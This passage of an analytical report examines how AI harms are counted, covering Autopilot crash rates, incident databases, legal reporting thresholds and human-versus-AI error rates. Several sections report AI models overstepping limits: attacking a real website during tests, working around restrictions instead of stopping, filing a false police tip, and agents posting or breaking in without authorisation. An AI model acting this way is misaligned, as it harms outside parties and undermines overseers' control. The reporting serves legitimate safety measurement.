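3. The same steps barely change the manual rate, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving was already close to the national mix.

Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters the adjusted Autopilot rate is higher than the manual one. Goodall also found that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners, who are rarely under 25, would raise the reported crash rates by about 11%, which matters when comparing them with the general public's.

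The 10% figure is uncertain because the adjustment depends on the severity threshold. Goodall took the 2.01 from a broad group of SHRP 2 crashes, including police-reportable ones, with a combined rate of 668 per 100 million miles. Tesla's manual rate averaged 49, much closer to the SHRP 2 rate of 27 for airbag crashes. Those airbag crashes were about as common on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as elsewhere (26), so using them for the adjustment would leave Autopilot with an advantage of about 47%. But SHRP 2 recorded only around nine airbag crashes, too few to establish how their rate varies by road type. An earlier analysis by Templeton (2020), which Goodall describes, used fatal crashes and also found that the advantage narrowed substantially.

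Goodall's study shows that road type could explain most of Autopilot's apparent benefit, but it can't establish that the remaining benefit is 10%. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, so the manual miles may include more of the difficult driving.

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures. It said it had found events in which no restraint had deployed, events it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the old and new figures and found that the corrections changed Autopilot's crash rate by up to 13% in a single quarter, but by less than 4% on average.

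The comparison group changed far more. Tesla had previously reported separate rates for manual driving with and without active safety features, but it now combined the two. A combined rate should lie between the two original rates, but in 8 of the 11 quarters it was higher than both. It closely followed the old rate for driving without active safety features, which is surprising because Tesla's automatic emergency braking switches itself back on at the start of every drive. For the first quarter of 2020, the new figure would make sense only if people had driven about six times as far without active safety features as with them.

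Goodall considers several explanations, including unusual definitions of when a safety feature is active and the omission of some crashes that occurred with the features on. The published data aren't enough to determine which is right. Over the same eleven quarters, Autopilot's unadjusted advantage over the main manual comparison group was 43% under the old categories and 62% under the new ones, although Autopilot's own average crash rate hardly changed.

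## What gets into an AI harm database?

Police forces and companies set different thresholds for reporting crashes, but they broadly agree on what a crash is. AI incidents, by contrast, had no consensus definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper's working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. Other collections define incidents differently, and their totals differ by a factor of about ten.

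### Four collections and their rules

The AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began in 2018, relies on human editors. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also look for cases themselves. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Was an identifiable AI system involved?
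- Did the system help cause the harm, so that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors normally leave out model errors confined to testing and service outages that only inconvenience people, however many they affect.

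Each event gets one entry, and editors attach later articles, lawsuits and recalls to it. In September 2024 the database held over 750 incidents supported by more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), so counting reports instead of incidents would give a total about four times as high. Editors may also deliberately record both a coordinated campaign and a notable event within it, in which case the same harm counts twice.

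The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of editors to collect incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that mention AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated news. The page gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and around 30 in another, a difference of more than 7,000 a year.

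Including hazards makes the threshold very low. Of 16 entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* dated September 1 to 16, 2026, eight are hazards. One is a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts, and another is a public argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. This is like recording a newspaper column about a dangerous junction alongside crashes in a road safety database.

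Another language model checks whether a new event matches one already in the monitor, and it appears to merge some unrelated events and count some single events twice. One September entry combines a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. Two other entries, dated a day apart, describe hostile groups misusing Anthropic's model Claude and probably come from the same announcement. The monitor also collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A story that develops over months could therefore add several events to the total.

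The AIAAIC Repository, an independent public-interest project, covers "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its scope is broad in a different way from the OECD's, because it can include controversies with no injured party and algorithms that are not AI.

The fourth collection, the tracker described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity. Because it isn't an independent count, agreement between its total and the database's doesn't confirm either figure.

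| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least serious entry | Near harm | Plausible future harm | As in the AI Incident Database |
| Who finds events | The public and the editors | Software that scans the news | Takes them from the AI Incident Database |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Language models | The same human editors |
| What one entry covers | One event or campaign | A cluster of news articles | One AI Incident Database entry |
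| Latest total | Entry numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) | About 17,048 (September 2026) | 1,600 (2026) |

The 1618 is the highest entry number, and the number of live entries may be lower because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers.

Entries also vary widely in how much harm they cover. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the AI Incident Database's additions from May to July 2026. One entry covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned wrongly, while two Florida families who received fake AI images of their missing dogs have an entry each.

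### Press coverage as an unstated threshold

An event can't enter these collections until somebody has described it in public. The OECD monitor accepts only news reports. The AI Incident Database also accepts court filings, regulators' notices and, if nothing better exists, social media posts, but much of its material comes from journalists. An event harmful enough to meet the written rule is therefore still left out if nobody finds it interesting enough to publish.

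Press coverage affects the capture rate rather than the threshold, but it works like a threshold because it mainly excludes ordinary events. Unlike a $1,000 damage limit, it can change without anyone deciding to change it. News outlets may stop covering lawyers who file briefs with invented citations once such cases become common, so the recorded number could fall while the true number rises. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some have received a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. A shrinking share could mean that a harm has become rarer or that editors have lost interest in it.

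Robotaxis show how much the press leaves out. Six of the entries that Atherton lists name Waymo. In these, its cars reportedly:

- drove into a flooded road and ended up in a waterway;
- entered light-rail tracks;
- blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting;
- caught fire after running over a firework;
- entered closed freeway construction zones;
- contributed to a cyclist's injury in a bike lane.

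None of these is the most common kind of robotaxi crash, in which someone else hits the car. Jang's data includes 2,450 automated-vehicle incidents, more than the AI Incident Database's entries for all kinds of AI combined. Many of those crashes might fail the database's causation test because the automated car was the one that got hit. But Atherton and McGregor consider a collision involving an automated driving system ordinarily worth an entry, so that test alone can't explain the gap.

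Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports, and to underrepresent harms that happen inside private organisations or affect marginalised groups. Editors can correct part of this imbalance, but their choice of what to research also skews the database. For example, Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than 2 million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and shouldn't be read as measures of how often harm occurred.

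Companies could fill many of the gaps because they know the most about their own systems' failures. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that they seldom do because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. Many instead collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but don't label it as harm.

### A 55% increase in what?

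A widely quoted growth figure comes from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report, which uses the AI Incident Database. RockCyber, a security blog, gives the Index's counts as 233 incidents in 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, and 362 in 2025, up another 55%. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the same database for 2025, which would make the increase 48%.

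The two counts may differ because they were taken on different dates. Editors keep adding old events to the database, and at least 37 entries added between May and July 2026 are dated 2025. If the Index assigns incidents to the year they happened, its 2025 total was about a tenth too low by August. The 2024 total must have had similar additions, so the growth rate may be more accurate than either count.

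Editorial work also affects how quickly the database grows. It added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton. Judging by the entry numbers, it added another 109 in the next three months, before the 148 from May to July. Additions rose by 37% from the first period to the last, but would have risen by 23% without the Kosovo entries.

Even a perfectly consistent count of incidents would leave out exposure, or how much people use AI. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% increase in incidents would mean 22% fewer incidents per use. If use also grew by 55%, the rate per use would stay the same. The OECD says on its incident monitor that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. News coverage doesn't measure use either, but the choice of denominator can determine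 whether incidents appear to be rising or falling.

The count also mixes different kinds of events. Deepfakes account for 179 of the 346 incidents in the Cybernews analysis, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies about half of all reported incidents as intentional. A person who clones a voice to steal money is using a system that works as designed. An increase in these scams would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't show that AI systems make more mistakes. The human baseline for these scams would be fraud committed without AI.

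The 55% increase is therefore good evidence that editors documented more AI-related harm in 2025. Harm itself probably increased too, given how much the technology has spread, but the figure doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per use.

### Legal thresholds

Legislators have set much higher thresholds than the databases. The table gives the main definitions and deadlines in the three laws.

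| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models | Duty for those models in force since August 2025, with EU enforcement since August 2026 |
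| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, under a framework modelled on California's | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

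The EU created a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing much of the high-risk regime, which had been due to start in August 2026.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unusually, its deception clause doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A company must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

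These thresholds are far above the one for robotaxis. Under the Standing General Order, an operator must report a scratch that its driverless car makes on another vehicle. Companies have no equivalent duty to report the small errors of chatbots and software agents, so the legally required reports won't show how common those errors are. The reports also won't be easy to study, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in 2027. McGregor adds that governments don't yet have the infrastructure to collect and analyse such data at scale. He points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as a possible route to federal incident reporting.

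Legal definitions also leave room for disagreement about what is "serious", so two companies could apply the same definition in good faith and report different numbers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated the same 10 incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act. With the original instructions, four of eight language models did worse than chance at matching the reviewers' agreed risk levels. One model reached the human standard, but only after the researchers revised its instructions using the same 10 incidents. The sample is tiny, and a risk level isn't the same as a serious incident.

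### What developers choose to disclose

Some incidents become public only because a developer chooses to report them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without an internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave it a live one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four.

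A transcript counts as exposure only if the model could have reached an outside system and had some reason to attack it. This was presumably true of only a small minority of the 481 million transcripts, so the four cases should be divided by the number in that minority. Dividing by all 481 million would understate the rate.

Anthropic also assessed its own incidents. It judged the actions misaligned, meaning contrary to what its models should do, but narrow in scope and unlikely to arise in ordinary use. It published one transcript so that others could examine the evidence, which is more than most databases can provide for an entry.

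On October 9 Anthropic published a second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in one case a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

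Disclosures like these improve the capture rate only for the company that makes them. A developer that never searched its transcripts would contribute nothing to the databases and could look safer than Anthropic.

### One false tip under every rule

The best-known case in the October report involved a Philadelphia police website. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families",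 as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

| Database or law | Would the tip count? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably, as a near harm | The tip reached a real police site, and something other than Claude stopped it |
| OECD monitor | Yes, as an incident or a hazard | The press covered it, and potential harm is enough |
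| AIAAIC Repository | Yes | The police objected publicly, which makes it at least a controversy |
| MIT tracker | Only if the AI Incident Database includes it | The tracker has no intake of its own |
| EU AI Act | No | It caused none of the listed harms |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and Claude misled the police and not its developer |
| RAISE Act | No | The law isn't in force, and a threshold like California's would exclude the tip anyway |

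The AI Incident Database's decision is the hardest to predict. The event, the system and its causal role are all clear, so the decision depends on harm. Editors normally exclude errors that remain inside testing, but this one reached a police department. They also tend to exclude wrong chatbot answers that nobody relies on, and a tip in a spam folder is similar. But Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for unauthorised actions and burdens on official procedures. They also accept a near harm if an outside factor broke a credible chain of events, and a spam filter or an alert officer would count. An editor who learned that no detective had spent time on the tip could reasonably reject the case.

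The OECD's language models would have to label the false tip either an incident or a hazard, and either label would add one to the total. In September the monitor classed unauthorised posts by OpenAI's agents on outside websites as an incident, partly because they could harm "communities and trust". The same reasoning would probably make the false tip an incident too, although "hazard" seems the better label for a message that had no known effect.

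The databases would also date the event differently. The AI Incident Database would date it to July 18, while the OECD monitor, which follows the news, would record it in October. No public source existed between those dates, so neither database could have included it. Anyone who counted July 2026 incidents in August would have missed it.

This event has no human baseline. Philadelphia's police presumably get false tips from people too, but nobody enters those in a harm database. Even a complete count of false tips from AI systems wouldn't show whether AI systems send more false tips per form filled out than people do.

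### Testing an incident count against the "evaluation contract"

Lin and colleagues warn against treating compliance data as evaluation data. They propose an "evaluation contract" that lists the assumptions that must hold before compliance data can support a comparison. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data exist.

The AI Index counted 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233, which someone might cite as evidence that AI systems became more dangerous.

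| Requirement | What the evaluator must do | How the count of 362 performs |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Show that the recorded event represents the quality in question | Poorly: about half of the database's incidents are deliberate misuse |
| Exposure | Specify the opportunities for the event to occur | Fails: no measure of use |
| Domain | Define the systems, users and conditions that the claim covers | Poorly: any AI system in any country, with uneven press coverage |
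| Capture | Document how events get recorded and classified | Partly: the rules are public, but the capture rate is unknown and changes |
| Governance | Explain data access, the choice of comparison and the evaluator's independence | Partly: the data are open and the editors independent, but there is no matched comparison |

Atherton and McGregor also ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they use a defensible measure of exposure as the denominator and explain coverage bias.

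Developers' disclosures have almost the opposite strengths. Anthropic can read its own transcripts and presumably knows how often its models had access to live websites, but it also decides what to publish and how to describe it. Lin and colleagues call this the "access–independence tension". They don't want to exclude operators, because a serious evaluation may be impossible without them, so they recommend open methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data to let others check the results.

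The contract is a useful checklist, but Lin and colleagues don't specify how much mismatch a comparison can tolerate, and they acknowledge that its use outside driving needs more investigation. The robotaxi research suggests that even badly matched compliance data can sometimes be corrected. Teoh and colleagues could correct theirs because operators had to report even minor crashes and Waymo published its mileage. Neither condition holds for most other AI systems. Lin and colleagues want developers and regulators to decide before deployment which outcomes and exposure data a later evaluation will need, because information nobody collected at the time may be impossible to recover.

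## Do AI systems make more mistakes than people doing the same work?

AI harm databases leave out the mistakes people make without AI, so they can't provide a human baseline. Citations, software and clinical notes are more promising for comparison because researchers have at least some data on human errors in each. People now do much of this work with AI, and they catch some of its mistakes and miss others. Many of the rates below therefore come from comparing people who use AI with people who don't, and only a few describe AI working alone.

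### Fake citations in court

Generative AI sometimes invents court cases, an error known as hallucination, and lawyers and litigants have cited the invented cases to judges. Legal data researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the judge did more than mention AI in passing and concluded, or at least suggested, that one side had relied on material that AI made up. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, although Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

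Charlotin therefore counts an error only if a court mentions it in writing, however serious or trivial the error is. If the opposing lawyer misses a fake case, or the judge spots it but doesn't mention it, Charlotin has no decision to collect. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a lower threshold, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. It reached 100 British cases in October 2026.

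Nobody publishes the number of filings people prepared with AI, which an analyst would need to turn Charlotin's count into an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* instead uses all US filings since January 2023, roughly 200 million. The legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026, or about 7 per million filings. But the 200 million include filings prepared without AI and filings that cite no cases. If people used AI for a tenth of them, the rate for AI-assisted filings would be ten times as high. Clio, which sells legal software, also warns that some fake citations go unnoticed.

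Even with the right measure of exposure, the database couldn't show whether AI makes more mistakes than lawyers do. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Lawyers can misrepresent cases without AI, but the database doesn't include those who do. By Vaquill's count, only 587 of the American entries involve a lawyer, while 885 involve people representing themselves. In 466 of those 587, the AI tool is listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so some judges presumably inferred the use of AI from the error itself.

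The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth, and largely credits better AI tools for the decline. Part of the decline may come from delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 729 cases between May 17 and October 10, but the quarterly figures imply only about 610 cases from that period, so more than 100 of the additions were probably older. The counts for the latest quarters are likely to rise as more decisions are found. Judges may also write about fake citations less often as such citations become routine.

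### Wrong details, misread sources and invented ones

Scholarly papers allow a better comparison because anyone can check a reference list, and researchers were studying citation errors long before chatbots existed. Three kinds of error can be counted: a wrong detail, such as a page number or a co-author's name; a real source that does not support the claim; and a source that does not exist.

People often make the second kind of error. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. In this field, a quotation is any claim that an author attributes to a source. The quotations dated from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all predate chatbots. About 16.9% were wrong in some way, including 8.0% that seriously misrepresented the source, and the error rate did not improve over those four decades.

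The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per reference or per quotation, because authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. Twenty-two studies reported only how many references they had checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations. The average error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the other 24. Without the adjustment, the 12.7% would be roughly 20%, so the adjustment probably explains most of the difference.

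Invented sources are harder to count because a genuine reference can also be impossible to find. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references had always failed to match, for example because of odd formatting, and the share of references that failed was fairly stable until late 2022. The paper treated that share as the ordinary error rate and attributed only the increase above it to AI. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints to 1.91% in social science working papers. The estimated total for 2025 was 146,932 hallucinated references across the collections studied.

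This method subtracts false entries without identifying each one, but it assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. It also divides the references AI invented by all references, including those that people found themselves, so the rate among references suggested by AI must be higher.

A second large audit found far fewer fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University found 4,046 among 97.1 million references. By the end of 2025 the rate had reached 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references checked, assuming an average of 39 per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedical journal articles in August 2025 was about 20 times higher, at 0.27%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two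 audits and shows that both covered about 2.5 million papers.

A likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number a major medical index gives each article. An invented article often won't have one, so this rule probably excluded many fabrications. According to Practical Neurology, the audit estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications it had missed.

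Checking software can also create apparent fabrications. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. The original software read the references from PDF files and often attached stray text to valid identifiers, which then failed to work. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained 9 of the 13 fabricated references.

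Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications with invented authors, titles or venues. Two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that only tested whether identifiers worked would have passed them. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, but İlter's 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25% treats the references as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about survey papers in general.

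Checking references by hand can separate wrong details from invented sources. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references in computing education papers whose author lists didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229, the reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. Another 225 had errors in the author list, most often missing names. One published classification scheme would call these hallucinations, although people also leave out co-authors. Denny and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained clearly false information and repeated searches found no matching publication. By that stricter definition, hallucinated references at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they affected 2.3% of papers.

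The increase was steeper at three language technology conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers from these conferences with at least one non-existent reference. Denny and colleagues report that 20 of these papers were from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

A few studies have tested AI alone by asking chatbots for references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an early study in which 43% of the real references from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. The table compares the kinds of error.

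| Error | People, mostly before AI | AI alone, 2023–2025 tests | Recent papers, with or without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail in a real reference | About 25% in medical journals | 24% to 43% | No estimate in these studies |
| Real source misrepresented | 16.9%, including 8.0% seriously | No estimate in these studies | No estimate in these studies |
| Source doesn't exist | Close to zero | 19.9% to 91.4% | 0.21% to 1.91% |

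The first row suggests that GPT-4 got details wrong about as often as medical authors, although the studies may have defined errors differently. In the third row, people clearly did better than the models tested, many of which are now old. The rates in published papers are lower because authors check their references and because many of those references were found without AI.

The most important gap is in the second row. People seriously misrepresent the source in about 80 of every 1,000 quotations, while even the highest estimate of invented sources is 19 per 1,000 references. If AI misreads sources less often than people do, it could reduce the total number of misleading citations even while adding some invented ones. Zhao and colleagues consider misused real sources the more common problem, but no method yet detects them reliably at scale.

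### Code that developers undo

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

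He and colleagues measured error mainly by counting reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Their human baseline is good in some respects because it includes the same developers at the same company before they adopted AI. Reverts didn't rise as a share of all pull requests, and may have fallen slightly, but the number of reverts increased. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests.

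He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that were reverts, not the share that were later reverted, so these figures only approximate how often developers undid AI's changes. If developers undo 2% of changes a month later, and output grows by 10% in that month, reverts will make up only 1.8% of the new total. The measure therefore slightly understates the rate at which changes are undone when a company's output is growing. He and colleagues also found that AI-authored pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts themselves, but that may only mean that developers rarely use AI to undo a change.

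Counting reverts also misses some defects. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem and removing the change is easier than fixing it. If they fix the code instead, the defect isn't counted. Security holes and code that works but is hard to maintain may go unnoticed for years.

Bug fixes could reveal some of the missing defects. At this company, fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI had introduced more bugs or made old ones easier to fix. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature. They consider this evidence only suggestive because they couldn't see whether the fixes touched the same files as the AI-authored changes.

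People also reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%, but nobody knows whether it catches the same defects. If it catches fewer, more defects will reach users, and some will never lead to a revert.

At other organisations, people are less likely to review AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. If both kinds of code had the same number of defects, reviewers would probably find fewer in the AI-assisted code.

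The evidence supports the conclusion by He and colleagues that quality did not drop suddenly, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted code has as few defects as code people write alone. That comparison will get harder, because the 10% of pull requests without an AI label may no longer be typical of human work.

### More vulnerabilities found

AI can make software look less secure by finding more of its existing flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's count of software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI.

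The count shows when someone recorded a flaw, not when a programmer created it. A vulnerability found in 2026 may have been in human-written code for a decade. More searching alone could therefore double the count, even if nobody writes worse software.

Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. If that share holds, more vulnerabilities will be exploited as the total grows. It would mean 1,400 exploited out of 100,000, compared with under 700 for the 2025 total. If AI had mostly added obscure flaws that attackers ignore, the share should have fallen. Attackers may be using AI too, or the newly found flaws may be as useful to them as the old ones.

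To find out whether AI writes less secure code than people do, researchers would need to scan similar AI-written and human-written programs with the same tools, then compare the number of flaws per thousand lines. The vulnerability count doesn't include who wrote the code or how much code was searched.

### AI-drafted clinical notes

Ambient scribes are AI tools that listen to a medical appointment and draft the clinical note. Researchers can compare these drafts with clinicians' notes more directly because both can describe the same appointment. Many researchers use versions of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire that scores qualities such as accuracy and organisation on a five-point scale.

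*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient service, with one note in each pair by a clinician and the other by AI. The scores below are averages.

| Quality | Clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Useful | 4.33 | 4.61 |
| Organised | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Comprehensible | 4.33 | 4.56 |
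| Total, out of 40 | 34.6 | 37.06 |

AI scored higher in total but lower on accuracy, which the questionnaire defines as being true and free of incorrect information. Both results are uncertain because there were so few notes. If each note received one score, the accuracy gap is three points across all 18 pairs, so a single bad note could account for it. The sample was small because the researchers had to collect it before the hospital's trial of the tool began.

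Larger comparisons also have mixed results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, physicians' notes scored modestly higher overall, but the AI notes weren't consistently worse. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared an AI tool with human scribes, who write notes for doctors. The AI notes were similar in quality to the scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. An overall average could hide that difference, particularly at a hospital that sees few children.

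In the same emergency study, physicians wrote significantly more of the note themselves when they used AI than when they had a human scribe. If the graders saw the notes after these additions, the scores partly measure the physicians' work. Grading the AI's unedited drafts would better measure how well the AI performs. Comparing the final notes that clinicians sign, with and without AI, is more relevant to patients.

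Notes with serious errors can also score well. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which ChatGPT's notes averaged 35.9, compared with 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed ones, even though 4 of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained fictitious elements. The questionnaire gives higher scores to thorough, well-organised writing, so an invented symptom may lower a note's score less than a missing heading. In another study in the review, GPT-4 made an average of 23.6 errors per case. About 20 of these were omissions and fewer than one was an incorrect fact, so the error rate depends largely on whether omissions are counted.

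*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* uses more suitable definitions. Physicians looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much it could harm the patient if uncorrected. They reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes that 31 physicians had produced with an AI scribe. But the reviewers were physicians using the tool, so they knew AI had drafted the notes. Applying the same definitions to notes that clinicians wrote alone would provide the missing human baseline.

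### Grading both kinds of work blind

Court decisions, reverts and vulnerability counts all depend on someone noticing an error in the course of other work. Researchers could instead take random samples of AI-drafted and human-written work, hide who wrote each item, and ask the same graders to look for the same kinds of error. The number of items sampled is then the denominator for each error rate. If graders find the same share of the errors in both kinds of work, the errors they miss don't affect the ratio between the two rates.

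Graders may not be equally good at spotting AI errors and human errors. Details that AI makes up tend to be plausible, so a doctor reading only the note from an appointment might miss an invented symptom but notice a clumsy human omission. Graders therefore need a source to check the work against, such as the recording of the appointment, the cited paper or the program's tests. Researchers could also plant known errors in both AI and human work and measure how many the graders find.

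Hiding who wrote a note is hard when AI notes are better organised than human ones. Putting all notes into one template would help, and researchers could check how well the blinding worked by asking graders to guess who wrote each note. For software, researchers would have to remove AI labels and compare changes of similar size and difficulty. The robotaxi study by Teoh and colleagues had no such blinding, because the coders judged only the automated vehicles' crashes.

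Published guidance supports parts of this approach. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all outputs in a comparison. It also recommends checking automated graders against human judgment on a representative sample. For comparisons between AI and people, it advises using a statistically robust human baseline.

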